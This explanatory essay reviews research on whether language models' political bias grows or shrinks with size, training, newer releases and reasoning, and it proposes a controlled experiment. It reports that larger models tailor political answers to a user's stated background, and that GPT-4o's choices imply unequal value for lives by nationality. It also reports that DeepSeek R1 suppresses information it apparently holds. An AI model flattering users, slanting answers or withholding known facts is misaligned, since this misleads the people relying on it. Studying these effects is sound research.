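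In the Astral Codex Ten post *How Do AIs' Political Opinions Change As They Get Smarter And Better-Trained?*, the blogger Scott Alexander concluded that training changed models' opinions more than size did. With more training on ratings, models agreed more with both liberal and conservative statements, but their agreement with liberal statements rose more, so they moved left overall. Larger models mostly just responded to the training faster. His conclusion about size relies on a chart that he thinks is mislabelled in the paper he was discussing. The models were also rated only for helpfulness, whereas companies normally train for harmlessness too.

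Larger models did flatter users more. The researchers gave the models invented biographies of the user, such as a liberal from Chicago or a conservative hunter from Texas, and asked the models whether they preferred a bigger or a smaller government. Above roughly 10 billion parameters, the models increasingly chose the answer that suited the biography, and training on ratings made little difference. In 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel found similar behaviour in much stronger models.

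In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) tested seven open-weight models on German politics using the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's official voting-advice questionnaire. On each statement, a model scores 1 for a party if their answers match, ½ if the model is neutral but the party takes a side, and 0 if they take opposite sides.

The researchers then placed the five main parties in parliament at equal intervals from −1 (the left-wing Die Linke) to +1 (the far-right AfD). A model's score was the average of these positions, weighted by how much it agreed with each party. For example, a model that agreed 70% with each of the three left-leaning parties, 50% with the centre-right CDU/CSU and 40% with the AfD would score about 13% left of centre.

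Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 9% left of centre, those with 32 billion 14%, and the largest 22%. However, both 32-billion-parameter models were reasoning models from developers other than Meta, so the best evidence on size comes from comparing the small and large versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, by Kurtulus and Kruspe, summarises an earlier study of the 2024 European election, which also found that larger models agreed more with left-leaning parties. That earlier study is only partly independent evidence, because it tested some of the same models.

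The slant towards Beijing in Chinese-language answers also grew with model size. In the bilingual test by Waight and colleagues, the judge rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable to China in 68.8% of pairs for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The rate was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. They write on their project page that the pattern "scales with model size", but two pairs of models are limited evidence for that. GPT-4o was also newer than GPT-3.5, so size was not the only difference.

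*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) tested 16 open-weight models on sentences that contained enough evidence for the right answer, changing only the name. In one, X publishes an ambitious policy plan, but its funding claims collapse when partners ask for verification. A model asked about X's credibility should answer "not credible" whether X is Sweden or Algeria. The models favoured left-wing politicians over right-wing ones and rich Western countries over poorer ones. The average bias was 0.105 in larger models and 0.076 in smaller ones. This seems to count especially strongly against the prediction that greater capability removes bias, because a model that reads more carefully should rely less on the name.

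*Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (2025) used logic puzzles to test two versions of Llama 3.1 for stereotyping. The 70-billion-parameter version reasoned better than the 8-billion one at every puzzle size. Stereotypes also affected it less in the small puzzles, but neither version was consistently less biased in the large ones. Perhaps a model is less affected by stereotypes when it can easily work out the answer and relies on them when it cannot. If so, a still stronger model should handle the large puzzles fairly too. That would be encouraging for political questions of fact, but not for disputes about values.

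### Random answers look centrist

Small models may look less slanted because they answer less consistently. Imagine two parties, Left and Right, that disagree on all 38 statements in a quiz. Three models side with Left on 70% of the statements they understand, and guess on the rest. The weakest understands nothing, picks Left's answer about 19 times, and looks perfectly centrist. The second understands half the statements and sides with Left about 23 times (60%). The third understands everything and does so about 27 times (70%). In general:

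measured share = 50% + c × (underlying share − 50%)

Here c is the proportion of statements that a model answers based on their content. All three models have the same politics, but the measured lean is larger in the more competent ones.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* found that the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, scored near the centre of the Political Compass. Its answers to individual propositions pointed left or right about equally often, as they would if it were guessing. The 27-billion-parameter version gave left-leaning answers to 71% of the economic propositions. In both the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, this share rose with each increase in model size.

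A rising share could still mean that larger models have stronger leanings. A rough check is to tell each model to answer as a left-wing libertarian and see how far left it can go. On the economic propositions, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma's share rose only from 56% to 57%, so it could hardly express the view. The largest Gemma's share rose from 71% to 84%.

For the four Qwen models, the default lean on social questions, measured as the distance from 50%, was always between 38% and 49% of the lean they showed when instructed. Most of the growth in default lean with model size could therefore come from larger models being better at expressing any view. Gemma's economic lean is harder to explain this way, because between the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions the default share rose from 61% to 71%, while the instructed share rose only from 78% to 84%.

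Random variation could also affect the other comparisons. It pulls the more-favourable rate towards 50%, so Claude Opus may have scored higher than Claude Sonnet partly because its Chinese and English answers differed more consistently. Elbouanani and colleagues divided each result by how much the model's answers to that sentence varied across names. A large model whose answers always shift by one percentage point in the same direction for a given name can therefore score as more biased than a small model whose answers shift by ten points in random directions.

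*Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) found that GPT-4's positions were more consistent across languages than GPT-3.5's, but not more neutral. Greater consistency matters because a consistent slant pushes all users in the same direction, whereas random errors push some left and others right.

Telling a model to be moderate can hide a consistent political lean. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, instructing the largest Gemma model to answer as a centrist cut the share of "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" answers on economics from 61% to 21%. But 64% of its economic answers still leaned left, down from 71%, and the direction of its answers on social questions hardly changed.

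### Coherent preferences and the value of lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied consistency directly. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers then gave each outcome a score μ and an uncertainty σ that best explained the choices:

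P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

Φ converts the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a large gap gives a probability close to 0% or 100%. If a model's preferences are coherent, one set of scores should predict most of its choices.

The scores predicted choices more accurately for more capable models. Circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, fell below 1% in the largest models. Unlike most studies of model size, this one also compared models by their results on a broad knowledge test, which is a closer measure of capability than parameter count.

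More capable models also had more similar preferences, as the optimistic prediction implies. But on a map of preferences over 150 American policy proposals, which also included simulated politicians, most of the models clustered on the left. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the preferences converge because the models share much of their pretraining data, in which case agreement between models is not evidence of neutrality.

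The most widely discussed result concerned human lives. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued American lives below Chinese ones and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. The researchers obtained such ratios by fitting a curve for each country, where N is the number of lives:

value = a × ln N + b

They then calculated an exchange rate, which is how many lives from one country had the same value as a given number from another. Suppose two countries have the same a but their b differs by 0.5. If a is 1, the exchange rate is about 1.6 to 1. If a is 0.2, because the number of people saved has little effect on the model's choices, the rate is about 12 to 1. A large ratio can therefore reflect low sensitivity to numbers as well as a preference between nationalities.

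The preference also depends on how researchers ask about it. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that survey-style measures of a model's values change with the design of the test. When GPT-4o could choose a neutral option, it valued lives equally across nationalities. Rewording the original question also greatly weakened its national preferences. One of the researchers behind the original result has said that letting models reason first brings the exchange rates much closer to one to one, which gives some support to the optimistic view.

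*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models' coherent preferences affect anything besides the choices that reveal them. It first confirmed that seven newer models had coherent preferences about outcomes, including saving the lives of people of different nationalities. The models then did writing and translation tasks set up as a competition, and were told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Judges preferred the work done for an outcome the model valued highly 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Work done under a plain instruction to try harder won 76.8% of comparisons. National preferences therefore may not motivate models, but their answers can be slanted without such motivation.

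Even the coherence may be limited to certain kinds of question. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgements about flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much a person would pay. No single set of values could reproduce the answers. But the models were estimating other people's preferences, so the result doesn't directly contradict Mazeika's.

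Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizen assembly, whose members they modelled on US census data. The model's political bias fell, including in scenarios outside the training examples. This suggests that even coherent preferences can be changed, but the researchers had to choose whose preferences would replace them.

### Newer versions

In *Think Again!*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) asked ten models survey questions on 20 subjects, from immigration to lifestyle. They scored each answer from 0 (neutral, or a refusal) to 1 (the strongest opinion). The models first answered directly, then reasoned before answering, and finally reconsidered that answer. The table gives the averages for four pairs of older and newer models.

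| Model | Direct answer | After reasoning | After reconsidering |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 2.5 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek 3 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Granite 3 8B | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

The newer model in each pair was less neutral and leaned further towards progressive and collectivist views. The Granite comparison is the most persuasive, because the two models are the same size and come from IBM, where the researchers work. The Llama comparison is weak evidence about the effect of release date, because the newer model has more than 20 times as many parameters. GPT-4o was only slightly less neutral than GPT-4 Turbo when both answered directly.

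Other studies found small changes in the same direction. Exler and colleagues placed Llama 3 models about three percentage points further left than the equivalent Llama 2 models. Elbouanani and colleagues measured more bias in newer Qwen models than in older ones of the same size (0.217 versus 0.182).

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported less bias in their later models, but both companies had trained for neutrality. DeepSeek's answers about China became more restricted as its models improved. Comparing older models with newer ones is therefore poor evidence of how capability alone affects bias.

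### Reasoning before answering

Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off removes many of these differences. In the experiment by Kour and colleagues, reasoning made four of the ten models more neutral and six less neutral. It tended to moderate the most opinionated models and make the most neutral ones more opinionated. Qwen 2.5, the most neutral model without reasoning, became less neutral with it, its score rising from 0.36 to 0.54.

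Reconsidering made eight of the ten models slightly more neutral again, sometimes because a model switched to answering as an AI instead of as a person. Even so, the average after reconsidering (0.55) was a little higher than for direct answers (0.53). The measure treats a refusal as neutral, so a model that answers after reasoning instead of refusing can score as less neutral without becoming more partisan.

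*Navigating the digital spectrum* found that trivial changes to the prompt affected Qwen 3's political positions less when the model reasoned. Its positions on the Political Compass spread over about half the area they covered without reasoning. But its economic position also moved left by an average of 0.33 points on a scale from −10 to +10. The two modes used different sampling settings, which may account for some of the change.

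Bladon and Bent's test of Qwen 2.5 is the best evidence that reasoning can reduce slant. The model's strong preference for China largely disappeared when it could explain itself before choosing. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026), Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues trained models to reason about how a person with a given political profile would answer questions on American, European or Swiss politics. Reasoning improved the match with the profiles, though it didn't remove all the bias. Matching a profile gives the model a fairly clear target, which an ordinary user's open political question does not.

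Elsewhere, reasoning made little difference. Anthropic found no significant effect on Claude's even-handedness, and OpenAI's o3 scored worse on bias than GPT-4o.

Two studies outside politics examined skills a model would need to recognize propaganda. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how Qwen3 32B and three Claude 4.5 models judged sources, with reasoning on and off. The models were influenced by professional-sounding descriptions of research methods, but treated sources with impossible statistics almost the same as those with valid ones. Turning reasoning on did not correct this in any of the four models.

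*Failing to Falsify* (2026) tested 11 models for confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports one's current guess. Models with less of this bias were better at discovering hidden rules, which supports the idea that good reasoning and open-mindedness go together. Turning on reasoning also improved the models' success, but not by reducing confirmation bias, as they still looked mainly for evidence that they were right.

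Studies of censorship can easily make reasoning models look worse than they are. *R1dacted* took 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had censored, and found that V3, the general model R1 was built on, censored only about 13% of them. But any other model would probably look better than R1 on prompts chosen because R1 censored them. A fair comparison would also include prompts that V3 had censored, or use prompts chosen without regard to how either model responded.

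*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) extracted R1's written reasoning and had V3 turn it into an answer, to see what R1's own answers leave out. If V3's answer includes facts that R1's omits, R1 had the information and a later step removed it.

### A test that would isolate capability

None of these studies varied capability alone. Larger models may receive more training text or more careful post-training. They may also know Chinese or German better, recognise a well-known quiz, or notice that they are being tested. Comparisons of base models with assistants are also hard to interpret. Elbouanani and colleagues found that post-training reduced bias from 0.432 to 0.346, while Rozado found that it strengthened the left lean.

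A better experiment would train models of several sizes from scratch on the same documents, in the same order. Researchers could invent a territorial dispute between two fictional countries, so that they controlled everything the models read about it. Most articles would repeat one government's account, but treaties and ships' logs in the same collection would show that some of that government's claims were false. Separate tests of mathematics and reading would confirm that the larger models were more capable.

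At each model size, post-training would reward one copy for using evidence honestly and a second for giving the government's account, while a third would receive only general instructions. The researchers would question every copy with reasoning on and off, asking separately about the false claims, the framing of the true ones, and which country should own the territory.

To correct for consistency, they could ask each question in both its normal and its negated form. A model that answers by content gives opposite answers to the two, while one that guesses does so half the time. If f is the share of pairs with opposite answers:

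c = 2f − 1

A model that sides with one country 60% of the time and gives opposite answers in 75% of pairs has a c of 50%, so the earlier formula gives an underlying share of 70%. A model that tends to agree with every statement would need a separate correction.

If capability removes slant by itself, the larger models should reject the false claims even when post-training rewards them, and their framing should be more balanced. If capability mainly helps the developer get the answers it wants, the copies that received different post-training should differ more in their answers as size increases. The larger models might also correct the false claims but still favor the government's view of who ought to own the territory, which would suggest that capability removes factual errors but not slant on values.

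Models small enough for a university to train might all be too weak to reason past propaganda, so a negative result would not show what the strongest systems can do. A cheaper version of the experiment could use continued pretraining on existing open-weight models of several sizes, as Waight and colleagues did with Llama 2, but those models would already have political leanings. AI companies could run the full experiment at a much larger scale.
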